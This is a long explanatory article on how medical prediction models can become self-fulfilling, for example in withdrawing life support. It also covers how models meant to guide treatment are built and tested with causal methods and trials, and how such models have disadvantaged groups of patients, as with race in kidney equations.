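The score predicted withdrawal of life support better than any other factor, including age and level of consciousness. Hospitals had recorded a withdrawal in 73% of the deaths. American guidelines advised against new decisions to limit care before the second full day in hospital, but half of the patients with the highest scores had life support withdrawn within 48 hours.

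Most of the deaths among patients with high scores followed a decision to stop treatment, so the high death rate in this group is weak evidence that the score is right. The figures don't prove that the score caused those decisions, though. A high score means a severe haemorrhage, and doctors would recognize many of these without calculating the score. Massad and colleagues also had no record of advance directives or of what families wanted.

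### What happens when treatment continues

If some of these forecasts are too pessimistic, patients should do better than predicted when doctors delay DNR orders. A 2015 study followed patients with severe brain haemorrhages at hospitals that avoided DNR orders for the first five days. Far fewer died within 30 days than the ICH score predicted. According to *Are do-not-resuscitate orders associated with limitations of care beyond their intended purpose*, nearly a third had no more than moderate disability after 90 days. However, the study had no control group and compared outcomes with the predictions of a score published in 2001. Other care had improved since then, and patients without an early DNR order may have been healthier to begin with.

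*Early care limitation after ICH in a population-based study* (Lambea-Gil, Camps-Renom and colleagues, 2026) followed 1,821 patients with intracerebral haemorrhage (ICH) across Catalonia. Doctors limited the care of 355 within 24 hours, for instance by ruling out surgery or a ventilator. Of these, 39 (11%) had at most moderate disability at three months. Doctors reversed the limits for 105 patients, and that group had much better results.

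| Early decision | Favourable result at three months | Dead at three months |
|---|---|---|
| Limited within 24 hours, then reversed | 26.7% | 54.3% |
| Limited within 24 hours and kept (patients alive at 24 hours) | 6.5% | 91.5% |
| First limited between 24 and 72 hours | 0% | 92.2% |

The patients whose treatment limits doctors reversed had been about as ill on arrival as those whose limits stayed. But doctors may have reversed the limits because they saw signs of improvement, so some of the difference in outcomes may reflect good judgement about who was recovering. Even so, more than a quarter of the patients whose limits were reversed did well.

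Lambea-Gil and colleagues suggest that decisions made after the first day matched the prognosis better, since none of those 102 patients had a favourable outcome. Doctors did have more information by then, and most of these patients had deteriorated. But a self-fulfilling prophecy would produce the same result, because a patient who might have recovered on a ventilator but didn't get one would appear in the table as a correct forecast.

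### How many of the dead might have recovered?

No one can observe what would have happened to patients who died after treatment stopped, so Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest Who Die After Limitations*, asked experts to estimate it. They used the records of 2,391 people treated at one Pittsburgh centre between 2010 and 2022 who were in a coma after resuscitation. 620 woke and left hospital alive, and 340 either became brain dead or left hospital still unresponsive. The other 1,431 died with their potential for recovery uncertain. Doctors had withdrawn life support from 867 of them because they expected a poor neurological outcome. The other 564 died of organ failure or another cardiac arrest, and Elmer and colleagues included them because doctors might have held back some treatments.

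The researchers recruited 38 specialists from several countries and showed each case to three or four of them on a video call. The specialists saw a structured summary along with the original brain scans and recordings of brain activity, and could ask for more information. Each then independently estimated the chance that the patient would have woken and survived to leave hospital if life support had continued. They chose from seven ranges, from zero to more than 50%.

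| Estimated chance of recovery | At least one expert gave this estimate | Every expert gave this estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% or more | 913 patients (63.8%) | 227 (15.9%) |
| 5% or more | 443 (31.0%) | 70 (4.9%) |
| 10% or more | 203 (14.2%) | 18 (1.3%) |

The 63.8% figure is the share of patients for whom at least one expert put the chance of recovery at 1% or higher, not the share who would have recovered. The median estimate was below 1%. "Recovery" also included surviving conscious but dependent on others, an outcome that many studies count as poor. The estimates suggest that most of these patients would have died or remained unconscious anyway, but a minority had a chance that some families would have wanted to take.

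To test the experts, Elmer and colleagues mixed in 30 patients who had recovered, without revealing the outcome, and the typical estimate for these patients was above 50%. They also showed the same experts 34 cases again at least a year later, and the answers changed little. But recognizing patients who clearly did well is easier than telling a 1% chance from a 10% one, and the data can't be used to check whether the experts could do that. The experts knew that the other patients had died. They had also gained their experience in hospitals where life support is often withdrawn, so they may share the pessimism that the study was trying to measure.

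Without such estimates, the data show only that between 26% and 86% of the whole group could have done well. The figure is 26% if all 1,431 patients would have had a poor outcome, and 86% if all of them would have recovered. A prediction model fitted to the records in the usual way implicitly assumes that all of them would have had a poor outcome.

Another approach is to find similar patients whose treatment continued. Harvard Gazette's *Brain injured patients may be taken off life support too soon* (2024) describes a study of traumatic brain injury in which researchers first used data on 1,392 patients at 18 American trauma centres to calculate how likely each was to have life support withdrawn. They could then look at patients who stayed on life support despite a high likelihood of withdrawal. The comparison is fair only if the calculation includes everything that influenced both the decision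 and the patient's outcome, and a doctor at the bedside may see things that the records omit.

UPMC's *Timing of Recovery After Severe Traumatic Brain Injury* (2026) describes a later study from Pittsburgh that also matched patients in this way and followed them for two years. More than a third of those fully dependent at three months had become at least partly independent by the end. IMPACT, an established prognostic model, had put some of them at high risk of death or severe disability. Shawn Eagle, who led the study, said such models were never meant for decisions about individual patients.

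### Evidence that the forecasts are often right

Other studies suggest that careful forecasts rarely give a poor prognosis to someone who would have recovered. *Prognostic value of ‘late’ electroencephalography recordings in patients with cardiopulmonal resuscitation* describes one hospital's protocol, which combines several tests and usually involves waiting at least seven days after a cardiac arrest. Some patients stayed on life support despite poor results, and none had an unexpected late recovery during long-term follow-up.

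*Use of Prognostication Instruments in Prognostication Procedures of Postanoxic Coma Patients* cites a large study in which no patient recovered well if any two kinds of test pointed to a poor outcome. But among the paper's own patients, doctors limited treatment early for about a third of those whose prognosis was indeterminate. Reliable tests don't protect patients whose treatment stops before the results are clear. In *Differentiating Late Awakeners from Non-Awakeners in Comatose Cardiac Arrest Survivors*, 74.3% of the patients who woke after more than 72 hours had good brain function at six months.

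Data from countries where doctors usually continue life support can help show how reliable the forecasts are. In South Korea, doctors don't routinely withdraw life support after a cardiac arrest, so deaths there mostly reflect the injury itself, according to *A machine learning framework for multimodal temporal prediction of neurological outcome*. A model fitted to Korean records avoids much of the circularity, but it might be inaccurate in a country with different patients and care.

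The max-ICH score partly addresses this problem for brain haemorrhage. Its developers left out patients with early limits on their care, which removed many deaths that followed a decision to stop treatment. But this also selects patients by treatment, so the score may be too optimistic for those whom doctors thought too ill for full treatment.

### How often does a model cause this harm?

The theory proves that harmful self-fulfilling prophecies can happen, but not that they are common. When van Amsterdam and colleagues' paper came out in April 2025, Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study suggesting potential patient harms* collected responses from British and American specialists. Most agreed with the warning, with some reservations about its scope. Ian Simpson, a professor of biomedical informatics at Edinburgh, said the NHS did not yet use AI models of this kind widely. It mostly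 used AI to help with diagnosis, where he thought the problem was less serious because doctors then choose treatment in the usual way. Peter Bannister of the Institution of Engineering and Technology said more complex situations still needed study.

Simpson was answering a question about AI, but the NHS does use simpler outcome models, including QRISK3 and SORT. These mostly direct extra treatment or monitoring to high-risk patients. If the extra care works, those patients tend to do better than predicted. The danger with such models is more like the pneumonia case, where a patient looks safe because of the care they get, and the score is then used to remove that care.

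A harmful self-fulfilling prophecy arises only when a poor forecast leads to a patient getting less of a treatment that works. Van Amsterdam and colleagues give a real example of a score intended to limit treatment, the Manchester score for small cell lung cancer, which doctors use to avoid overtreating patients who are expected to do badly. Ewen Harrison, a professor of surgery at Edinburgh, described to the Science Media Centre how a hospital could limit treatment this way unintentionally. In his example, the hospital introduces a model to find knee replacement patients who need intensive rehabilitation, but it runs short of physiotherapists and gives the sessions to those with the best forecasts. The others recover slowly, as predicted.

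The studies of life support also don't isolate the effect of a model. In the decisions they examine, a score was at most one influence, alongside scans, experience and the family's wishes. None of the studies compared hospitals that used a score with hospitals that did not. In the SUPPORT trial, survival forecasts made no difference to DNR orders.

A forecast can fulfil itself only if it affects treatment, so the risk depends on how firmly the hospital ties treatment to the score. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical rule that refuses ECMO to anyone with less than a 10% chance of survival, which excludes patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant. Without ECMO, their survival gets worse. If ECMO later improves enough to save many of these patients, the hospital won't find out, because none of them will have received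 it.

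## How should a model meant to guide treatment be built and tested?

A patient deciding whether to have a treatment needs to know their risk with it and their risk without it, but an ordinary prediction model gives only a single risk. Estimating a patient's risk with or without the treatment is called prediction under intervention. Good data on outcomes aren't enough to build a model that does this, because each patient either had the treatment or didn't, and nobody can observe the outcome of the other choice.

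### One patient, two risks

Let Y be 1 if a patient has the outcome, such as death within a year, and 0 if not. Statisticians write Y(1) for the outcome the patient would have with the treatment and Y(0) for the outcome without it. For patients with characteristics x, the two risks are

risk if treated = E[Y(1) | X = x]

risk if untreated = E[Y(0) | X = x]

E is the average over all patients with those characteristics. Because the outcome is coded as one or zero, this average is the share who have the outcome. Subtracting one risk from the other gives the treatment's average effect for these patients.

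An ordinary model estimates E[Y | X = x], the risk under whatever care patients received.

Van Geloven and colleagues argue that a patient's risks with and without treatment are more useful than the difference between them. A drug that lowers a risk from 3% to 1% and one that lowers it from 40% to 38% both reduce it by two percentage points, but patients may feel differently about taking them. Sometimes one risk is enough to make the decision. If the risk without treatment is very low, there may be no reason to treat, however well the drug works.

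They also want developers to define exactly what the model predicts before fitting it. For a model that guides statin treatment, the definition might look like this.

| What to define | Example |
|---|---|
| Patients | Adults without cardiovascular disease who do not take a statin and could safely start one |
| Moment of use | The appointment at which doctor and patient discuss starting |
| Outcome | Heart attack or stroke within ten years |
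| Options | Take 20 mg of atorvastatin a day for ten years, or take no statin for ten years |
| Predictors | Facts the doctor has at that appointment |

QRISK3 fits most of this description but not the row on options, because some people in its data started a statin later. The wording of the options also matters, because many people who start a statin stop taking it, so "start a statin" has a different effect from "take a statin for ten years".

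### Correcting a confounded comparison

Suppose a hospital has records of 1,000 patients with the same disease. Half were severely ill, and doctors gave a drug mainly to them.

| | Got the drug | Died | Did not get it | Died |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 100 | 5 (5%) | 400 | 40 (10%) |
| Severe | 400 | 80 (20%) | 100 | 40 (40%) |
| All | 500 | 85 (17%) | 500 | 80 (16%) |

In the bottom row, the drug looks slightly harmful, although it halves the risk of death in both groups. The treated patients did worse overall because most of them were severely ill before treatment.

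Standardising corrects this by applying each group's risk to the mix of patients in the whole hospital, which is half mild and half severe:

risk if everyone got the drug = ½ × 5% + ½ × 20% = 12.5%

risk if nobody got it = ½ × 10% + ½ × 40% = 25%

Weighting is another way to get the same answer. Only one in five mild patients got the drug, so each treated mild patient counts five times, to represent themselves and four untreated patients. Four in five severe patients got it, so each treated severe patient counts 1.25 times. The weighted deaths among treated patients are 5 × 5 + 80 × 1.25 = 125 out of 1,000, or 12.5%. The same calculation for untreated patients gives 250 deaths, or 25%.

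A model that includes severity as a predictor would give a severe patient the figures from the severe row, 20% and 40%. But a characteristic needed to correct for confounding doesn't have to be a predictor in the model. For example, if measuring severity requires a scan that most doctors can't order in time, researchers can use severity to correct the comparison and still leave it out of the model.

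If the hospital had never recorded severity, its records would contain only the bottom row of the table, and a model fitted to them would predict that the drug raises the risk from 16% to 17%. Adjusting for something else might not help. If the hospital recorded age, and every cell of the table had the same mix of old and young patients with the same risks, standardising by age would still give 17% and 16%. A million such records would give the same wrong answer with less statistical uncertainty.

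### Three conditions for using records

A prediction under intervention from ordinary records depends on three assumptions.

- **No unmeasured confounding.** The records must include everything that influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes this as treating past decisions as if they had been randomised among people with the same recorded characteristics, and gives the decision maker's own assessment as an example of what can break the assumption. In a hospital, that could be a doctor's impression that a patient looks worse than the blood results suggest.
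- **Some patients of each kind both with and without the treatment.** If doctors had given the drug to all 500 severe patients, the records could not show how such patients do without it. Software would still produce a figure, by extrapolating from the mild cases.
- **A well-defined treatment.** "Losing weight" can mean dieting, surgery or a wasting illness, with very different effects on survival. A single risk for "if you lost weight" would mix them together.

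Researchers also have to consider how patients came to be in the data. Van Geloven and colleagues discuss models fitted only to people with heart conditions, which predicted a lower risk of death for obese patients than for others. As with smokers and covid-19, the likely reason is that heart patients who aren't obese more often have another, more dangerous cause of their illness.

Researchers can check the second condition by counting patients, but no calculation on the records can prove the first. Without the first condition, the records leave a wide range of possible risks of death. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) explains that the width of this range equals the share of people who did not get the treatment in question. In the invented hospital, 85 of the 500 treated patients died, and if the other 500 had also got the drug, anywhere from none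 to all of them might have died. The risk if everyone got the drug is therefore between 8.5% and 58.5%. If no one got it, the risk is between 8% and 58%. Any narrower range depends partly on assumptions, so developers should state and defend them.

### What randomised trials supply

In a randomized trial, neither severity nor any other unrecorded factor can influence who is assigned the drug. Researchers can then fit one model to the patients assigned to the drug and another to those assigned to go without, and use the two predictions directly. According to van Geloven and colleagues, purely predictive methods can do this only in trials.

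Many trials exclude older people and those with several illnesses, who make up much of a hospital's work, and most trials are too small to support a detailed model. Patients also stop taking the drug or drop out. Randomization then still gives a fair estimate of the effect of being assigned the treatment, but estimating the effect of taking it for ten years requires the same kind of correction that ordinary records need.

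A common solution is to estimate each patient's risk without the treatment from the records of a large population, and to take the treatment's relative effect from trials. In a logistic regression, the developer fixes the weight for treatment at the trial's value and estimates the other weights.

### One relative effect, different starting risks

If a drug reduces everyone's risk by a quarter, the people at highest risk gain most.

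| Risk without the drug | Risk with it | Fall in risk | Patients treated to prevent one event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 3% | 1 point | 100 |
| 12% | 9% | 3 points | 33 |
| 40% | 30% | 10 points | 10 |

This approach needs only one number from the trials, which often measure it well. It also gives doctors a reason to use a risk score to choose whom to treat, as long as the score estimates risk without treatment.

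Sperrin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention*, point out that this simple method needs a trial effect that holds for patients like those the model will serve and comes from an analysis that adjusted for the same characteristics as the model. The adjustment matters because a drug can reduce the odds of death by less across a whole group than for each patient in it. Suppose a drug halves the odds of death for everyone, and half of the patients have a 20% risk without it while the other half have an 80% risk. Their risks fall to 11% and 67%. The average risk falls from 50% to 39%, which reduces the odds by only 36%. A developer who put that overall figure into a model that already separates the two groups would underestimate the benefit for both.

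Repeated use of a model can cause a different error, counting part of a drug's benefit twice. British patients are supposed to have their cardiovascular risk assessed every five years. Suppose a man with a systolic blood pressure of 140 has a 12% risk, and a blood pressure drug would cut it by a quarter, to 9%. He starts the drug and his pressure falls to 130. At the next visit, the model calculates a lower starting risk from the new pressure, say 10%, and cuts that by a quarter too, giving 7.5% instead of 9%. Sperrin and colleagues avoid this by continuing to enter the pressure he had before treatment. This keeps the predictions consistent, although it assumes that his untreated pressure would not have changed with age.

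They also wanted one model to handle many interventions, including changes in diet and exercise that medical records rarely contain, so they modelled each intervention through its effect on blood pressure, weight and other risk factors. This assumes that the diagram of what causes what is right, and that two ways of lowering blood pressure by the same amount prevent the same number of heart attacks through that reduction.

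Fixing the weights at their causal values made the models' predictions slightly less accurate for 4 million people in British primary care, with an average gap of 0.5 percentage points between predicted and observed risk. This is understandable, because taking a blood pressure drug is a useful marker of higher risk, as in the PREDICT equations. The final version uses an ordinary model for the first visit and a separate causal model for any later change, which reduced the gap to 0.1 points. This comparison covers only people's risks under the treatment they actually had, so the predictions for other options still depend on the trial results and the diagram.

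### When the effect itself differs between patients

A single relative effect can't describe a treatment that helps some patients and does nothing for others, like radiotherapy in the earlier example of fast- and slow-growing tumours. For such a treatment, a developer has to estimate how the effect changes with the patient's characteristics, usually by adding interaction terms to a regression. This is much harder than estimating a single effect.

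Suppose a trial of 2,000 patients, half men and half women, is just large enough to detect a drug's average effect. The estimate for each sex rests on 1,000 patients, so it has twice the variance of the overall estimate. The difference between the two estimates has the sum of their variances, which is four times that of the overall estimate. The trial would need 8,000 patients to measure this difference as precisely as the average effect. If the difference is only half as large as the average effect, which is more realistic for many drugs, detecting it takes another four times as many, or 32,000. A model that lets the effect vary with ten characteristics has to estimate ten such differences.

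A model built from too few patients will treat chance variation as real differences and recommend withholding a useful drug from people who happened to do badly in one trial. Unless there is strong evidence for a difference, it is usually safer to apply one relative effect to each patient's own risk. The warfarin trial's finding of harm to Black patients is more believable than one found by searching through dozens of subgroups, because the researchers planned the comparison in advance and had a biological reason to expect a difference.

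### Testing a model before anyone acts on it

Testing usually starts with trying the model on new patients, preferably from other hospitals and later years, and measuring its discrimination, calibration and net benefit. Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024), in *TRIPOD+AI statement*, say that there is no such thing as a validated prediction model, and prefer the term "evaluation".

Testing predictions under intervention requires an extra step. Suppose a model that doesn't use severity tells every patient in the invented hospital that their risk without the drug is 25%. Of the patients who went without it, 16% died, but they were mostly mild cases. Comparing the two figures directly would make the model seem to greatly overestimate risk. Weighting those patients to represent the whole hospital raises their death rate to 25%, which matches the prediction. Testing the model therefore requires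 the same assumptions as building it.

The hospital can next run the model silently, making predictions for current patients without showing them to clinicians. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes such a test of a model for detecting blocked kidneys in infants' ultrasound scans. The AUC fell from 0.90 in development to 0.50, no better than chance. The new patients differed in age and in which kidney was affected, and the format of the images had changed. After the researchers corrected these problems, the AUC rose to between 0.85 and 0.91.

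A silent run can also show how often the model would send an alert, and whether the data it needs arrive before the decision. Because clinicians don't see the predictions, it can't show whether they would make better decisions with the model. The hospital should decide beforehand what to do if the silent model flags a patient who seems to be in immediate danger.

### Estimating a new policy from past data

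A treatment policy assigns a treatment to every kind of patient. If π(x) is the treatment that policy π gives to patients with characteristics x, the expected result of the policy is

E[Y(π(X))]

When an outcome is harmful, a lower rate is better. Researchers can use the risks in the invented hospital to calculate this rate for policies that nobody has tried.

| Policy | Expected deaths per 1,000 patients |
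|---|---|
| What doctors did | 165 |
| Drug for nobody | 250 |
| Drug for mild cases only | 225 |
| Drug for severe cases only | 150 |
| Drug for everyone | 125 |

The calculation uses the patients whose actual treatment matched the policy and weights them to represent all the patients. For "severe cases only", these are the 400 severe patients who got the drug and the 400 mild ones who did not. Each counts 1.25 times, so their 120 deaths become 150. If the unrecorded reasons for treatment also affected survival, every figure in the table except the first is wrong.

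Data from past trials avoid that problem. In *Blood pressure-lowering treatment strategies based on cardiovascular risk versus blood pressure*, Karmali, Lloyd-Jones and colleagues (2018) pooled 11 trials of blood pressure drugs, with 47,872 participants. They compared treating people with a high predicted cardiovascular risk to treating everyone with a systolic pressure of 150 or more. Selecting by risk would have prevented the same number of events while treating 29% fewer people. This is good evidence for selecting by risk, though the estimate depends on doctors and patients following that policy.

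Policies with many successive decisions are much harder to evaluate. Komorowski and colleagues' AI Clinician (2018) recommended doses of fluids and of drugs that raise blood pressure for patients with sepsis, and revised them as the patient's condition changed. *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates* (2026) notes that its evaluation relied on estimating the new policy's results from data on care that doctors had chosen themselves, and describes this as a source of difficulty. For example, if doctors agreed with a policy half of the time at each of ten decisions, only one patient in 1,024 would have had the recommended treatment throughout, so in a database of 10,000 patients the estimate would depend mainly on about ten. Some statistical methods also use the other patients' records, but they need further assumptions.

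### Why trials often randomise wards or hospitals

Past data can't show whether clinicians will read a prediction, believe it and act on it. Van Geloven and colleagues therefore recommend finishing with a randomised trial that compares patients' outcomes between hospitals that use the model and hospitals where clinicians decide as usual.

Researchers could instead randomise individual patients, showing the doctor a prediction for some and not for others. But a doctor who has seen several alerts about kidney injury may start watching for it in every patient. The comparison group then gets part of the intervention, and the trial underestimates the effect. Many models also come with training, new staff duties or feedback to the whole team, which a hospital can't provide for only half the patients on a ward. This is why the antibiotic trials randomised whole hospitals.

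The price is a larger trial. Patients on the same ward share staff, equipment and habits, so their outcomes tend to be similar, and each additional patient provides less new information. With m patients per ward, the number needed grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where ρ is the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between wards. With 100 patients per ward and a ρ of only 0.02, the trial needs 2.98 times as many patients as one that randomised individuals. The number of wards matters as well. If a trial randomises only four hospitals, one unusually good one can decide the result.

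Some trials give the model to every hospital or clinic but randomise when each one starts, as the Pennsylvania trial of prompts for cancer clinicians did. Hospitals that all want the model find this easier to accept. But because more sites use the model towards the end, researchers must separate its effect from other changes over time.

### What the trials have found

An alert can be accurate and still not help. Wilson, Martin and colleagues (2021) tested one in *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*, a trial with 6,030 patients at six American hospitals. The software applied a standard rule, simpler than a regression, to creatinine results. When a patient met the definition of acute kidney injury, the system randomly assigned the patient to an alert in the health record or to usual care, so the same doctor could have patients in both groups.

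| Outcome | Alert | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Worsening kidney injury, dialysis or death within 14 days, all hospitals | 21.3% | 20.9% |
| Death, two non-teaching hospitals only (765 patients) | 15.6% | 8.6% |

Overall, the alerts made no difference. The excess of deaths at the non-teaching hospitals might be partly due to chance, since it comes from a small part of the trial. The trial did not establish a cause, but doctors becoming more watchful with all their patients can't explain the excess, because that would have made the two groups more alike. Checking how accurately the software detected kidney injury would not have revealed this possible harm.

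Reviews of trials suggest that decision support changes clinicians' behaviour more reliably than patients' outcomes. Kwan, Lo and colleagues (2020) combined 122 controlled trials, most of them randomised, in *Computerised clinical decision support systems and absolute improvements in care*. Many of the systems were simple reminders. Only 30 of the trials reported clinical endpoints, and these included intermediate measures such as blood pressure control.

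Another review, *Clinical impact and quality of randomized controlled trials involving interventions evaluating artificial intelligence prediction tools* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2021), covers traditional statistical models as well as machine learning. The review *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice* (Han, Acosta and colleagues, 2024) covers AI.

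| Review | Trials | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Kwan and colleagues | 122 | 5.8 percentage points more patients got the recommended care; a median of 0.3 points more reached clinical targets |
| Zhou and colleagues | 65 | Nearly two-fifths of the tools showed no clinical benefit over standard care |
| Han and colleagues | 86 | 81% had a positive main result, mostly for diagnostic yield or performance |

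The 81% success rate is weak evidence about treatment decisions. Many of those trials tested software that helps doctors find growths during a colonoscopy, and finding more growths does not necessarily prevent more cancers. Most of the trials also took place at a single centre. In Zhou and colleagues' review, machine learning tools succeeded more often than traditional statistical ones, but not among the 17 trials with a low risk of bias.

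In 2026 there was still little evidence about how these models affect care. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (Taj, Osman and colleagues, 2026) notes that many models perform well on past data but few have been put into use and assessed for their effect on care. *Real-World Effectiveness of AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support in Primary Care* (Jain, Wu and Wang, 2026) describes the effects on decisions and patient outcomes in family practice and outpatient clinics as uncertain.

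### What TRIPOD+AI and PROBAST+AI ask for

Two sets of guidance shape how researchers report and judge prediction models. Both apply equally to regressions and machine learning.

TRIPOD+AI is a 27-item checklist for reporting studies that develop a model or evaluate its performance. Several items bear on treatment decisions. Researchers should describe the model's intended purpose, its users and its place in the patient's care. If relevant, they should also describe any treatments patients received and how they accounted for those treatments in the analysis. If the model sorts patients into categories, they should explain how they chose the thresholds.

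These items would help a reader spot many of the problems that come from ignoring past treatment. But TRIPOD+AI is a guide to reporting, and Collins and colleagues state that it does not prescribe how to build a model or measure a study's quality. A developer can comply by writing that some patients took statins and that the analysis ignored this. The checklist doesn't require developers to state which treatment options the predicted risk assumes.

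*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) is a tool for judging the quality of prediction models. It has 16 questions about how researchers developed a model and 18 about how they evaluated it. The questions cover the patients and data, the predictors, the outcome and the analysis, including whether the study had enough patients and whether it measured calibration and net benefit appropriately. The assessor also judges whether the model suits its intended use.

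None of the 34 questions in PROBAST+AI mentions treatment. The tool defines "bias" as systematic error in the estimate of how well a model predicts, so a model can have a low risk of bias and still be a poor guide to whom to treat. A careful assessor could object that the pneumonia model, for example, doesn't suit decisions about sending patients home, but would have to notice the problem unprompted.

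Van Geloven and colleagues propose adding a description of the assumed treatment to both tools. This small change to the forms would make it harder to publish a model "to guide treatment" without saying what happens to a patient who doesn't get the treatment. Neither tool covers trials of a model in use, which have separate reporting guidelines: DECIDE-AI for early tests with clinicians, SPIRIT-AI for trial protocols and CONSORT-AI for trial results.

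## Which patients lose out when a model guides treatment?

A model that guides care can improve patients' outcomes on average but worsen them for one group. In the COAG trial, genetic dosing of warfarin made no overall difference but gave Black patients poorer control of anticoagulation, and Britain's liver transplant score has tended to rank younger patients below older ones. One possible fault is a term for a group, such as race, in the model's formula. Deleting that term does not fix the other possible faults. The model may predict the wrong thing, its data may describe some patients badly, or the threshold or criterion applied to it may count against them.

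### Predicting cost instead of illness

Many American health systems offer extra nursing support and easier access to appointments to patients with complex needs. Places are limited, so software helps choose who gets them. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one widely used model at a large teaching hospital, using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. The model did not use race. It predicted how much each patient's care would cost, with about equal accuracy for both groups.

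Cost is a poor measure of illness when some sick people get less care than others. Care for Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, probably in part because Black patients had more difficulty getting to a doctor. Because the model used cost to measure illness, it gave Black patients lower scores than equally ill white patients.

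The hospital automatically put forward patients in the top 3% of scores. At that cut-off, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients averaged 3.8. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that selecting equally sick patients from both groups would have raised the Black share of those put forward from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The researchers then worked with the manufacturer on a version that predicted a combination of health and cost. With this version, the excess illness among Black patients at any given score fell by 84%. Neither a list of the original model's inputs nor a calibration check would have exposed the fault, because race was not an input and the cost predictions were accurate. Someone had to ask whether cost was the right thing to predict for this programme. Illness is also an imperfect target, because extra nursing does not necessarily help the sickest patients most.

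### Race in the kidney equation

Starting in 1999, the standard American equation for estimating kidney function (eGFR) from creatinine gave Black patients a higher estimate than other patients with the same blood result. *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026), an Associated Press report in The Philadelphia Inquirer, traces this adjustment to studies with few Black participants and a false theory about creatinine levels.

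The 2009 version of the equation for estimating kidney function multiplied a Black patient's result by 1.159, according to *Impact of Removing Race Coefficient from Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimation Equations*. American patients can start to build up waiting time for a transplant once their kidney function falls below 20 (in millilitres per minute, adjusted for body size), as *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease* explains. Suppose a white patient and a Black patient of the same age and sex have the same creatinine, and the equation without the multiplier gives 18. The white patient can start to build up waiting time, but the Black patient can't, because their estimate is 18 × 1.159, or 20.9.

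The Black patient has to wait until the unadjusted figure drops below 17.3. If kidney function falls by three units a year, the multiplier delays the start of waiting time by about 11 months. At half that rate of decline, the delay is nearly two years.

A task force set up by two American kidney organizations compared 26 ways of estimating kidney function over ten months, according to *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation*. It recommended an equation published in 2021 that researchers had refitted without race. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets American transplant policy, required race-neutral estimates from mid-2022. This change didn't help Black patients already on the list, who had joined it late because of the race-based estimates. From 5 January 2023, the network had their waiting times backdated, according to UNOS's *Waiting time adjustment approved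 for kidney transplant candidates affected by race-based calculation*.

HealthDay (2026) summarizes a study of the policy by Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues, which covered 181,314 transplant candidates.

| | Result |
|---|---|
| Candidates given extra waiting time, January 2023 to June 2025 | 21,119 |
| Median time added | 1.7 years |
| Total time added | 51,061 years |
| Immediate change in transplants, Black candidates | 5.3 more per 1,000 listings |
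| Immediate change in transplants, all other candidates | 0.6 more per 1,000 listings (could be chance) |

By the end of the study period, 7,484 of the patients with extra time had received a kidney. The study compared rates before and after the policy began, so something else that happened at the same time could have contributed to the jump in Black candidates' rates. But the policy is the most likely cause, because other candidates' rates barely changed when it began, and both groups' rates then followed the same slight downward trend.

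Moving some people up a waiting list normally moves others down. Black patients made up 31% of candidates, so with a fixed supply of kidneys, their gain would have meant roughly 2.4 fewer transplants per 1,000 listings for everyone else. No such drop appeared, and The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that the overall transplant rate rose during the study.

Fewer than one in three Black candidates received extra time. Some of the rest had gone straight into kidney failure without an earlier diagnosis and had lost no time because of the equation. Others had probably lost time but couldn't prove it. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* followed 274 Black patients whom one transplant centre considered eligible. Of these, 109 received extra time, 104 lacked the necessary laboratory records, 26 had already had a transplant, 26 had left the list, and nine had died. Because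 the remedy depends on old test results, it does least for people who have moved between hospitals or rarely saw a doctor.

### Worse predictions for some patients

A model can work less well for some groups even if it has a sensible target and no term for race. *Potential for Algorithmic Bias in Clinical Decision Instrument Development* distinguishes a measured difference in performance from features of the data or design that might cause one, such as having few patients from a group. Finding such a difference requires an audit that reports results for each group.

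*Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models for advance care planning* (Lu, Sattler and colleagues, 2022) describes audits at Stanford of two models meant to prompt doctors to discuss patients' wishes for the end of life. The records company Epic sold one, and Stanford built the other. To avoid waiting years for deaths, the researchers asked clinicians whether they would be surprised if each patient died within a stated period, and counted "no" as the outcome to predict.

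| | Epic model | Stanford model |
|---|---|---|
| Share of at-risk patients flagged, hospital medicine | 20% | 69% |
| Share of at-risk patients flagged, inpatient cancer care | 27% | 89% |

The audit found no difference in performance between men and women, but both models flagged a smaller share of at-risk patients among Hispanic or Latino men whose race was recorded as "Other". If doctors rely on the prompts, more of these men will miss the conversation and may get treatment they would have refused. Separate checks by sex and by race could have missed this problem because it affects one combination of the two.

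The finding is tentative because small subgroups give uncertain figures and because the audit used clinicians' expectations in place of actual deaths. If doctors are too optimistic or pessimistic about a group, a model that predicts its deaths correctly will look wrong. The audit took 115 hours of staff time over eight to ten months, and poor demographic records were among the main obstacles.

Sometimes the error is in the measurements. Pulse oximeters, which clip onto a finger, can overestimate oxygen levels in patients with darker skin. A model that uses those readings will tend to underestimate how ill these patients are, even if its developers choose the weights carefully. In the warfarin trial, information about gene variants was missing.

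### Frailty scores and blanket DNR orders in 2020

In March 2020 British hospitals feared running out of intensive care beds. In a rapid guideline published on 20 March, NICE told doctors to assess adults on admission with the Clinical Frailty Scale, which runs from 1 (very fit) to 9 (terminally ill). If a patient scored 5 or more, doctors were to question whether intensive care was appropriate.

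The scale, designed for older people, depends heavily on how much help a person needs in daily life. An 85-year-old who has recently started to need help with washing has often lost strength throughout the body and may not survive weeks on a ventilator. A 30-year-old with cerebral palsy may have needed the same help since childhood and have healthy lungs. Both could score 6, which is over the cut-off, although their chances of recovery are very different.

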